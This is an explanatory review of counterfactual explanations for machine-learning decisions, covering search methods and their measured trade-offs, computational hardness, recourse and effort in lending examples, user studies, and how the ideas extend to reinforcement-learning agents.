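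Mixing two real records can produce an unrealistic one. If the applicant's nearest accepted customer were at $(0.4, 2.6)$, copying only the savings would give $(0, 2.6)$. The bank would accept this record, but it is less typical than either of the two it came from. The plausibility reward should guard against this, but the printed formula multiplies two gains, so a step that lowers both the score and the record's realism earns a positive reward.

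FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, returns only real records and also takes into account the path to them. It links each record in the training data to others close to it, gives links through sparse regions a higher weight, and looks for the chain with the lowest total weight from the factual instance to a record with the desired output. That record must lie where data are dense enough. The applicant might get a chain of customers, each slightly better off than the last, ending with one whom the bank accepted. The developer decides how close two records must be for a link and how much density is enough. The links don't show whether anyone has ever moved from one record to the next, since each record belongs to a different person.

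### Measured trade-offs

The largest of these comparisons is now somewhat dated. In 2022 Brughmans and colleagues ran ten algorithms, including four versions of NICE, on 40 datasets. They explained 200 predictions per dataset for a neural network and for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They ranked the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 on each prediction. The average ranks of the four versions of NICE with neural networks were:

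| | Nearest real record | Optimised for sparsity | Optimised for proximity | Optimised for plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 5.17 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Proximity | 5.10 | 1.86 | 1.72 | 3.48 |
| Plausibility (autoencoder) | 3.10 | 4.07 | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| Plausibility (five nearest records) | 1.92 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 2.76 |
| Also valid for the random forest | 94.3% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 81.3% |

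The sparser explanations were also closer to the original records, but they were less plausible. As the last row shows, if the bank replaced its neural network with a random forest trained on the same data, nearly a third of the sparse explanations would stop working, compared with about 6% of the unaltered real records. The version that optimised the autoencoder score did slightly worse on that score than the real records it started from.

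An algorithm that found no counterfactual for a prediction got the worst rank for that prediction, so the ranks partly measure reliability. DiCE found a counterfactual for 70% of predictions by neural networks and 63% of those by random forests. It took an average of about two minutes for neural networks and 34 minutes for random forests, whereas the slowest version of NICE took 0.08 and 2.1 seconds. To compare all the methods under the same conditions, Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE without gradients, which slowed it down.

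Dandl and colleagues (2024) tested two proxies for plausibility on artificial data, where the true probability of each record is known. Their own score comes from an adversarial random forest, which learns to tell real records from synthetic ones while the synthetic ones improve until it no longer can. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf of a tree, so multiplying their densities there and summing over the leaves estimates the density of the whole record. The median rank correlation with the true probability was 0.84 for this score and 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real record, which MOC uses by default.

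The forest can also generate records with chosen features held fixed. Used inside MOC or alone, it produced more plausible counterfactuals on average than NICE or MOC without the forest. Dandl and colleagues report no major loss of sparsity or proximity overall, but the forest used alone did worse on both in one of the two-dimensional datasets. They tested only ten instances per dataset.

Němeček and colleagues tested LiCE on 500 people from each of three datasets, using a small neural network. Two of the datasets concern credit:

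| Method | Valid / also actionable | Negative log-likelihood | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Give Me Some Credit* | | | | |
| DiCE | 100% / 100% | 29.1 | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| FACE | 98.8% / 14.8% | 29.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Exact search, distance only | 100% / 100% | 27.9 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| LiCE, weighted likelihood | 100% / 100% | 25.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| LiCE, median requirement | 60.0% / 60.0% | 18.3 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
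| *German Credit* | | | | |
| DiCE | 99.2% / 3.4% | 51.0 | 27.7 | 8.7 |
| FACE | 28.2% / 11.2% | 44.2 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Exact search, distance only | 99.4% / 99.4% | 43.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| LiCE, weighted likelihood | 99.4% / 99.4% | 28.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| LiCE, median requirement | 99.4% / 99.4% | 29.9 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. The distance measure is the one from the 2017 proposal. The FACE row shows the version that links each record to its nearest neighbours.

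How much a criterion such as plausibility worsens the others depends heavily on the data. On the German data, LiCE found records that were far more likely at the same average distance, so the nearest record must often have had a more ordinary alternative close by. On the other dataset, the median requirement almost doubled the distance and more than doubled the number of changes, and for 40% of people the solver found nothing within its two-minute limit.

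These figures are somewhat biased towards LiCE, because the network that guided its search also measured the likelihoods. Each method also failed for different people, so the averages don't cover the same group. DiCE succeeded at least 99% of the time here, but 63–70% of the time in the 2022 comparison, which used different datasets and settings. Neither rate alone is a good basis for choosing a method.

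### How hard the search can get

Some of these failures may be unavoidable. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proven results on how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. For some models, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For others, the problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

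| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Nearest plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | no result |
| Linear threshold model, like the bank's | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard | no result |
| $k$ nearest neighbours | NP-hard in most cases | no result |

The results for plausibility assume the worst case, in which a neural network classifies records as plausible or implausible. Adding such a check makes the search hard even for a linear model. For nearest neighbours, the search is hard except on continuous data with $L_2$ distance, where it takes polynomial time.

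Artelt and colleagues add three theorems about approximate answers. The theorems concern the 2017 objective, the squared error plus a weighted cost of change, for inputs made up of yes/no features. Unless P = NP, which would make NP-hard problems of this kind efficiently solvable, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best one, where $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ can be any polynomial. The theorems hold for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, into a search for a counterfactual.

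The exponential factor is less of a concern for a bank that keeps its records. With 100 yes/no features, a valid record differs from the applicant's in at least one feature and at most 100, so any valid record the bank already has is at most 100 times as far away as the nearest possible one. The exponential factor must therefore come from cases in which finding any valid record is hard, and NICE avoids these by starting with one.

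The theorems also concern worst cases, and they don't settle whether the same results hold for continuous features. Artelt and colleagues accept that heuristic searches often give useful explanations, and suggest aiming for reasonable counterfactuals rather than optimal ones. If a regulator required the smallest possible change from every neural network, no known method could guarantee it.

### Changing the model

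The methods so far take the model as given. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the model so that the counterfactuals people find for it are more plausible to begin with. During training, their program repeatedly picks some training records, searches for counterfactuals for them under the current model, and pairs each result with a real record from the target class. It then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

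$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[s_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}}) - s_\theta(x^+)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\text{adversarial loss} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\text{penalty}.$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's raw score for the target class, $x'_{\text{CE}}$ is the counterfactual and $x^+$ is the real record. The term in brackets raises the scores of real records and lowers those of counterfactuals until the two are hard to tell apart. The adversarial loss penalises the model for misclassifying half-finished counterfactuals, which have changed so little that they should keep their old label. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

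The program can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. It copies the counterfactual's age into the real record before comparing the two, so age cannot help the model separate them. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to the protected feature, under fairly strict assumptions about the data.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on four artificial datasets, four real tables and a set of handwritten digits. Implausibility, measured as the average distance from a counterfactual to real records of the target class, fell by 16% on average and by as much as 59% on one artificial dataset. It fell by 10–11% on three of the real tables and essentially not at all on the fourth, a census dataset. When the program protected some features, the distance people had to cover fell by 18% on average, but it rose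 by 18% on data about credit card defaults and by 35% on the digits. Altmeyer and colleagues think the distance rose in those two cases because the counterfactuals were more plausible.

Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, except on *Give Me Some Credit*, where it dropped substantially. The models were also much more robust to adversarial attacks. The search found valid counterfactuals less often on some datasets, with the success rate falling from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on the credit card data. Altmeyer and colleagues say that longer searches can raise these rates. But they measured plausibility and distance only on valid counterfactuals, so the averages leave out the people for whom the search failed.

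*Give Me Some Credit* is the hardest case to interpret. It had the largest fall in distance with protected features, 66%, but the model's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, so something other than the intended protection must have shortened the distances. A lender would also have to justify the loss of accuracy, because a changed model makes different decisions about real applicants, including those who never ask for an explanation.

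### Asking a language model

With a language model, one can skip the search and ask the model how the input would have had to differ to change its prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by having language models make predictions and then edit the inputs to change their predictions.

When the instructions were simply to give a counterfactual, the edits were usually valid but much larger than necessary. When the instructions were to make a minimal change, the edits were usually too small to alter the prediction. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern across several models and datasets. For the loan applicant, the equivalent would be advice to save 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, when 2.5 is enough.

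A model can propose a large edit that changes the decision without knowing where the decision boundary is, since almost any model would approve someone with enormous savings. To propose a minimal edit, it must predict its own behaviour close to the boundary, and the models mostly could not do this. Edits too small to change the decision are the more worrying failure, because the person reading one cannot tell that it is false. A developer can catch these by running the model again on the edited input. The developer can also look for smaller valid edits this way, but that is again a search.

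## Does the smallest change help the person who receives it?

Most search methods rest on the assumption that a short distance helps the person who receives the explanation. If she wants to act on the explanation, a short distance helps only if the nearest counterfactual instance is also the easiest to reach, and if she would still get the decision she wants after making the changes. If she only wants to understand the decision, the explanation has to teach her something about the model. Researchers have examined whether explanations help people act mostly through argument and calculation, and whether they help people understand mostly through experiments.

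### Side effects

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a bank that lends to anyone whose annual salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which leaves her $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Raising the balance is the smaller change, so the explanation includes only that.

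Suppose people save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to her balance, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000, so she gets the loan with a much smaller raise than she would need if only her salary changed. Karimi and colleagues estimate that this raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly. Yet her new record, $(85{,}000,\ 28{,}000)$, is further from her original one than the nearest counterfactual is, because a distance function also counts the $3,000 that she saved without extra effort.

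Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions. They look for the cheapest set of actions $A$ that gets the desired output:

$$\min_A\ \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^A) = y'.$$

Here $x^A$ is the person's record after the actions have had their effects. It comes from the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. If each feature is a function $g_i$ of its direct causes $\text{pa}_i$ plus a background factor, the steps reduce to

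$$x^A_i = \begin{cases} x_i + \delta_i & \text{if she acts on feature } i \\ x_i + g_i\bigl(\text{pa}_i(x^A)\bigr) - g_i\bigl(\text{pa}_i(x)\bigr) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Only the changes $\delta_i$ that she makes herself count towards the cost. The second line gives a balance of $25{,}000 + 0.3 \times 85{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 28{,}000$. In the equation, savings rise as soon as salary does, whereas a real applicant would have to wait for them to build up.

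The advice can also fail because changing one feature changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that their rice would yield more at a higher altitude. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving the paddy may not improve the predicted yield. The applicant from the first loan example has the same problem. A higher income would lead her to take out a third loan, so she would also have to turn that loan down to get the result in her explanation. Keeping a feature constant then takes effort, which the distance doesn't include. Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the listed changes is sure to lead to the nearest counterfactual instance only if the changed features affect no others.

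They also tried the method on German credit data. The model classified a 32-year-old man with a 24-month loan of $1,938 as a risk. His nearest counterfactual was to be 38, which meant waiting six years. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. It took 42% less effort. For 50 people the model had turned down, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree.

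These figures depend on a causal model that Karimi and colleagues got by fitting linear regressions to the same data, so they show what people would save if the fitted equations were true. The main objection to the whole approach is that the calculation needs every equation and assumes that no hidden factor affects several features at once, and a bank rarely knows that much about its applicants. Gajcin and Dusparic describe later work that proves nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. They also mention a method that finds recourse with high probability from a diagram of which features affect which.

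A bank could still account for the few relations it knows. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that one could calculate the effect of a change in income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic world. That seems a sensible minimum for a bank that gives advice, and it requires far less than a complete causal model.

### Effort

Karimi and colleagues measure the size of an action by dividing each change by the feature's range in the data, so their measure still depends on how much people differ from each other, as the distance in the 2017 proposal does. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that such scales have little to do with how hard a change is for the person who makes it.

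They imagine two lenders whose training data differ, so that the first counts $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job and the second counts $10,000. Suppose both would accept an applicant if she had $7,500 more income or one more year of employment. For the first lender, the raise is worth 1.5 years, so the nearest counterfactual is another year in the job. For the second, the raise is worth 0.75 years, so the nearest counterfactual is the raise. The lenders give the same applicant different explanations, even though their requirements are the same, and neither has asked her which change would be easier.

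The answer depends on her circumstances. In another of their examples, the applicant needs either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait. If she needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature to mention. But a new job also resets her length of employment, so she could reach the stated income and still not get the loan. If she had stayed and waited for a raise, both features would have improved, and a smaller raise would have been enough. She would not learn this from an explanation that mentions only income.

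The same change can also be easy for one person and hard for another. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) measures each person's effort as the cost of the lowest-cost intervention that gets the favourable outcome, so that effort can be compared between people. *Fair Recourse for All* cites research in which minor changes to the data made recourse up to 20 times as costly for marginalised groups. Both kinds of figure are reliable only if the cost function is accurate.

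An obvious remedy is for the lender to learn more about each applicant, perhaps including her health, her family and her plans to study, so that it can judge what is feasible for her. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender that wants to respect her choices first has to intrude on her private life. People tell lawyers such things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interests.

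The lender can instead offer several different counterfactuals and let her choose. This seems better, since she already knows how hard each change would be for her. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations will eventually reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret. How many it takes depends on the model. At the made-up bank that scores income and savings, any two points on the boundary reveal the line between acceptance and refusal. Two or three explanations would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of features.

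### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have a savings account. Of these, 90% repay their loans, compared with 50% of the others, and the bank lends to a group if it expects at least 80% of its members to repay. For an applicant without an account, the smallest change that would get the loan is to open one, which takes ten minutes.

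If the account is only a sign of careful habits, opening one changes the prediction but leaves her chance of repaying at 50%. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) requires meaningful recourse to improve the outcome as well as the prediction, so this recourse does not qualify. She may still be content with the loan unless she misses a payment. The bank would probably call opening the account gaming. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as one case of a wider problem, which is that a lender assumes people will change a feature in the way it has in mind, when there are often other ways to change it.

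The advice can also undermine itself. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and Barocas and colleagues point out that borrowers may change their behaviour en masse because of earlier explanations. Suppose that every refused applicant opens an account, and that a share $\alpha$ of the bank's new training data comes from after this change. The repayment rate among account holders in the combined data is

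$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(0.5)(0.9) + \alpha(0.7)}{(1-\alpha)(0.5) + \alpha} = \frac{0.45 + 0.25\alpha}{0.5 + 0.5\alpha}.$$

The 0.7 is the average of 90% and 50%, since everyone now has an account. The rate falls from 90% when $\alpha = 0$ to 70% when $\alpha = 1$. Once more than a third of the data is new, the rate drops below 80%, and the bank starts refusing people with accounts, including the careful savers who never needed advice.

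*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines the property that this advice lacks. Let $\hat{L}$ be the original model's decision, with 1 for acceptance, and $\hat{L}^m$ the decision of the best model for the mixed data. A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if

$$\hat{L}^m(x) \ge \hat{L}(x)$$

for everyone in the group and for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Whenever recourse works with the original model, it must also work with the updated one, however much of the data is new.

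A margin beyond the decision boundary, the usual protection against a change of model, does not help here because the feature itself is no longer informative. Whether the advice in the example remains good depends on why account holders repay. If savings help people make payments when money is short, those who open an account and fill it will also repay 90% of the time. The rate among account holders then stays at 90% for every $\alpha$, and the advice remains good.

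This also affects the other protection, the contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A bank that promises loans to people who build up savings expects to be repaid. But if having an account is only a sign of good habits, promising loans to people who open one commits the bank to loans that half of the borrowers will not repay. Lenders are therefore unlikely to make such promises without some evidence that following the advice improves repayment, which again requires causal knowledge.

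### The lender's choice

Many valid counterfactuals usually exist, and the lender decides which one the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. She learns that she would have qualified with a higher income, but the explanation refers to a high-interest loan. She might have needed to reduce her debt to get the low rate, and she may not know that a lower rate exists. A lender could pick the rate it thinks suits her, or the one that earns it the most.

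A lender that must always give the nearest counterfactual can still change which feature the explanation mentions if it also sets the distance function. It can do this by rescaling income or length of employment, and the explanation will still be true of the model. *Fair Recourse for All* cites a proof that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness.

The nearest counterfactual can also be the wrong thing to disclose to someone who wants to know what counted against her. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. Official guidance from 1985 suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. The bank that needs $3 \cdot \text{income} + 4 \cdot \text{savings}$ to reach 10 would refuse an applicant with an income of −1.5 and savings of 1.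 Her income puts her 4.5 points below the average applicant and her savings put her 4 points above, so the official method gives her low income as the reason. The nearest counterfactual by $L_1$ leaves her income unchanged and adds 2.625 to her savings, which are already above average.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation have different purposes. Someone who plans to apply again needs to know what is easiest to change, while someone who suspects discrimination may need to know about features that are hard or impossible to change, such as race. A search for the smallest change tends to leave these features out.

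### Closest or most plausible?

Few researchers have checked any of this with people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers that proposed 100 methods between them. Only 36 of the papers included a user study. The study tested a particular method in 25 papers, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 21%, and compared one method with another in only 7. Keane and colleagues add that many of the studies had too few participants or poor statistics. The count is five years old, so it is weak evidence of the current share.

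In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones in an online game. The player is a zookeeper who feeds a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, she chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks. Growth depends on plant 2, but only if she includes one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. She is not told this rule. After every second round, she sees what she could have fed the aliens for a better result. Half of the players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other half saw plausible ones, which here meant ones from the training data.

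Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept repeating the same answers. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals did better towards the end than those who saw plausible ones, with larger packs in round 11 (by 0.7 standard deviations) and round 12 (by 1.1). The researchers had expected the plausible ones to help more. Over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

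The players with larger packs could not explain the rule any better than the other group. When asked which plants mattered, they classified an average of 2.9 of the five correctly, compared with 3.2 in the other group and 2.5 for random answers. The two groups also rated the explanations about equally helpful. The closest counterfactuals did improve performance in the game, possibly because a small correction to one's last choice is easy to carry out.

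This is only limited evidence against plausibility. Kuhl and colleagues point out that beginners know nothing about alien diets, so no diet can seem more realistic to them than another. No diet was actually more typical, either, because the full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often and the training data were a small sample from it. Restricting the suggestions to training data therefore made the changes larger without making them more realistic. With loans or medical records, where some combinations are common and others impossible, plausibility might justify the larger changes.

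*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) also reports that players who saw counterfactuals did better than players who saw no explanation.

### The counterfactuals people make

For *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues collected counterfactuals from people. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, along with the wrong and right labels for each. The students edited each image with a digital pen and eraser "to help the program correctly label the image". Half the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Delaney and colleagues then ran four search methods, including the 2017 method, on the same images.

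The students' edits were much larger than those of three of the methods, by both $L_1$ and $L_2$ distance. The fourth method, Revise, which uses a generative model, made changes about as large as the students' or larger. Students asked to make minimal changes edited less than the other students, but still more than those three methods. The students' images were also more typical of the correct digit. The network's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for their images and between 0.33 and 0.66 for those of the four methods. In a pilot with five people and 30 doodles, the participants turned a "mushroom" back into a helicopter by adding rotor blades, while the search methods changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

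It seems safe to conclude from Delaney and colleagues' experiment that people asked to correct an image go well past the decision boundary, to a picture that another person would recognise. Delaney and colleagues also conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble a typical member of the other class. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nobody chose between explanations. The students also edited with a pen and an eraser, so they couldn't make the faint changes across many pixels that a search program can. And the comparison used the average of all the students' edits to an image, which may look more typical than any single edit.

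Kuhl and colleagues found that small changes worked better, while Delaney and colleagues found that people make large ones. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The zookeeper is adjusting her own choice, so she can use a small correction immediately. A changed image is useful only if people can see the change, and the smallest change is often invisible.

### Counterfactuals or causes?

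Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether counterfactuals teach people to predict a system's decisions. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app considers units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person has a full stomach. In a training phase, each participant predicted the app's answer for 40 people and then saw the correct answer with one of three messages:

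- a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit on 3 units instead of 4;
- a cause, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units";
- the bare result, "John is over the limit".

They then predicted 40 new cases with no feedback.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
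| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the cases were over the limit, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Counterfactuals improved accuracy significantly over showing the result alone, but by less than five percentage points. Accuracy did not differ significantly between counterfactuals and causal explanations, though participants were clearly more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted the app more when it gave them.

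Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Here the ratings differed although accuracy barely did, and the alien game found a difference in performance but none in ratings. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin app. Explanations that used contrasting rules made people feel they understood the system better, but people predicted its advice no more accurately and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

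Participants in the alcohol study were better at judging cases by gender or a full stomach than by weight, drinking time or units, and they improved between the two phases only for gender and stomach. Warren and colleagues suggest that methods should favour categorical features, and know of none that do. But the pattern was the same in all three groups, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals about categories are better explanations. A feature with two values may just be easier to learn about than drinking time, which took 60 values in the materials.

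Every counterfactual in this experiment changed one feature in steps until the model's answer changed. All of them were therefore sparse and fairly close to the original input, so the results do not show whether counterfactuals that changed more features or were more distant would have worked less well.

### Understanding, contesting and acting

In the experiments, counterfactuals improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, though not in every task. There is less evidence for particular criteria. Closeness helped people improve their choices in an artificial game. The evidence on sparsity is mostly about which explanations people prefer. Keane and colleagues describe studies at the University of Ulm in which people rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one. This counts against methods that always minimise the number of changes, but people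 may like an explanation without learning more from it. The evidence for plausibility also comes from ratings. Delaney and colleagues report that participants in the Ulm studies rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from the 2017 method.

The most relevant result for contesting a decision is about counterfactual explanations in general. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of how the input would have had to change helped people spot unfairness in individual cases better than other kinds of explanation did. However, Keane and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that avoided sensitive features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more. Those were ordinary factual explanations, but a nearest counterfactual that happens to leave race unchanged could plausibly have the same effect. Neither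 result gives a reason to prefer the closest counterfactual, and the second is a reason to show sensitive features when the model uses them.

Evidence from studies of people is weakest on whether they can act on an explanation, although most of the criteria are meant to serve that purpose. Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rated explanations differently depending on whether they used features that a person can change. The participants only rated the explanations and did not act on them, and the researchers found it hard to say which features count as changeable in real life. The case for causal recourse rests on calculations like those with the German credit data. To test it, someone would have to follow refused applicants until they applied again, and record what they changed, how difficult the changes were and whether they got the loan.

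## What changes when the model is an agent acting over time?

A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision does not include the steps that would take the applicant from her present record to the one the bank would accept. For an agent, the rules of the environment determine much of this path, because they fix which states can follow which. A method that treats the agent's state as another record ignores those rules. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore argue that researchers cannot apply the definition of a counterfactual explanation to reinforcement learning unchanged.

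On their grid of keys and locks, suppose that someone asks why the agent stepped right. The answer can differ from an answer about a loan in four ways:

- States are linked in time. The agent may have stepped right because it picked up the blue key several steps earlier.
- The reason may lie ahead, because the blue lock is on the right.
- The agent may balance several aims. It might cross the ice because its training made speed count for more than safety, and this is not a feature of the state.
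- There is no fixed training set. A bank's past applicants show what realistic records look like, whereas an agent produces its own data as it acts.

Chance matters too. The ice may or may not cause an accident, so the same actions can end in different states.

The Markov assumption seems to weaken part of this argument. The policy takes only the present state as input, so earlier steps can affect the action only through their effects on that state, such as which key the agent carries. A complete explanation of the policy's output therefore needs no history. But a user may also want to know how the agent got the blue key, or why training produced a policy that crosses ice, and the present state is not enough to explain either.

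### What varies and what needs explaining

The 2017 template has two parts, the variables that change and the score that changes with them. For an agent, Gajcin and Dusparic allow five kinds of variable, which they take from a model of agents' decisions by Richard Dazeley and colleagues:

- State features, such as the colour of the key that the agent carries.
- Goals. A self-driving taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expects, because it is on its way to collect another passenger. If its goal had been to deliver the first one, it would have taken the shorter route.
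- Objectives. A car fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front. It would have slowed down if it had put safety before speed.
- Events. A car makes a detour that it would not have made if the shorter road had been open.
- Expectations, meaning laws, social conventions and ethical rules. For example, a robot that waits for people to leave a lift might have gone straight in if nobody had expected it to wait.

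The output being explained can be a single action, a plan or a whole policy. A passenger in a self-driving car may well ask about its plan, such as why it took one route rather than another, but is unlikely to ask why it changed its steering angle slightly. Plans have received little attention so far. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one.

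A counterfactual can change an agent's objective in much the same way as it changes an income. Suppose the agent can reach the blue lock in three steps by crossing two icy squares, each with a 10% chance of an accident, or in seven steps on dry ground. If an accident counts as much as ten extra steps, the icy route is equivalent to $3 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5$ steps on average, so the agent takes it. The two routes are equal when an accident counts as much as 20 steps, so the explanation could be that the agent would have taken the dry route if accidents had counted more than twice as much.

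Whether the new kinds of variable need new methods depends on how developers built the agent. If the policy takes both the goal and the state as inputs, the two together can serve as the factual instance, and the 2017 definition applies unchanged. Otherwise, changing the goal requires training a second agent, which may differ from the first in other ways. The categories also overlap, since a blocked road that the car's cameras detect is already part of its state. Gajcin and Dusparic support the wider definition with examples like these but did not test it experimentally.

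Users may also want to know why an agent keeps behaving in a certain way. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) sorted the papers in three earlier surveys by what they explain, and counted 105 about single actions, 11 about one sequence of actions and 192 about whole policies. They argue that none of these categories covers recurring behaviour. In their example, a music service plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Each choice may be fine on its own, and much of the policy is unrelated to the fault. They propose measuring such a behaviour with a number, here perhaps the share of requests, and asking why it is high. *TalkToAgent* (2025) similarly separates questions about one action at one moment from questions about a style of behaviour or an entirely different control strategy.

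### The criteria for an agent

Gajcin and Dusparic go through seven criteria and describe what each would have to become:

| Criterion | For a single prediction | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | The agent picks the desired action, or follows the desired plan or policy |
| Proximity | Similar features | Similar features, goals and objectives, and few steps apart |
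| Sparsity | Few changed features | Few changes, allowing for the fact that a goal may be harder to change than a feature |
| Actionability | No change to features that developers mark as fixed | Also no change to what the environment's rules fix, such as the position of a target |
| Plausibility | Similar to the training data | No agreed meaning yet |
| Causal consistency | Respects causal relations, where people know them | Follows from using the environment's own actions |
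| Recourse | Any actions open to the person | Only actions that the environment allows |

The strategy game StarCraft provides an example of recourse. If a player asks why the agent did not attack, the answer might be that attacking would be the best action after building an army, which the rules let the player do.

Some of these entries specify what researchers should measure but not how. The 2017 distance used the spread of the data to put changes in income and loans on a common scale, but no such scale exists for changes of goal and position. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest starting from research on the similarity of reward functions, and note that how hard it is to change a goal may depend on the user.

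It is also less clear who would act on the explanation. A loan applicant can change her own record, and a StarCraft player can make the suggested moves, but a passenger usually can't change what the taxi does. The steps then describe what the agent could have done, which is more useful to its developers than to the passenger.

### Similar features, many steps

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the main conflict with a chess position. They looked for a position in which the best move would be to move the piece on c4 to c8, using FACE, the method that links similar records into a chain. The position FACE found looked much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. This can happen because FACE links positions by similarity, without checking whether a legal move connects them.

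In chess, a pawn can advance one square in a single move but can never go back. The number of steps between two states therefore depends on the direction, whereas the usual distances between features are the same in both directions.

A corridor of nine squares makes the conflict easier to measure. The agent is on square 4 with the blue key. The blue lock is on square 6, the red lock on square 2 and the red key on square 8. The agent can walk past locks, and swapping keys takes one action. It steps right, towards the blue lock, and we want a state in which it would step left. Count one unit of distance for each square by which something moves, and one for a different key:

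| Counterfactual state | Distance in features | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on square 4 with the red key | 1 | 9 |
| Agent on square 7 with the blue key | 3 | 3 |
| Blue lock on square 3 | 3 | impossible |
| Agent on square 8 with the red key | 5 | 5 |

Of the three states the agent can reach, the one with the closest features takes the most actions to reach. The agent would have to walk four squares to the red key, swap keys and walk four squares back.

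The same problem arises in driving. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) describe a car that would have avoided a crash if it had been one lane to the left or right. Another vehicle was in the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. The two counterfactual states are equally simple, and only the events before the crash show which one was possible.

Counting steps is much harder than comparing features. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. Gajcin and Dusparic accept in their survey that programs would have to estimate the number of steps in large environments.

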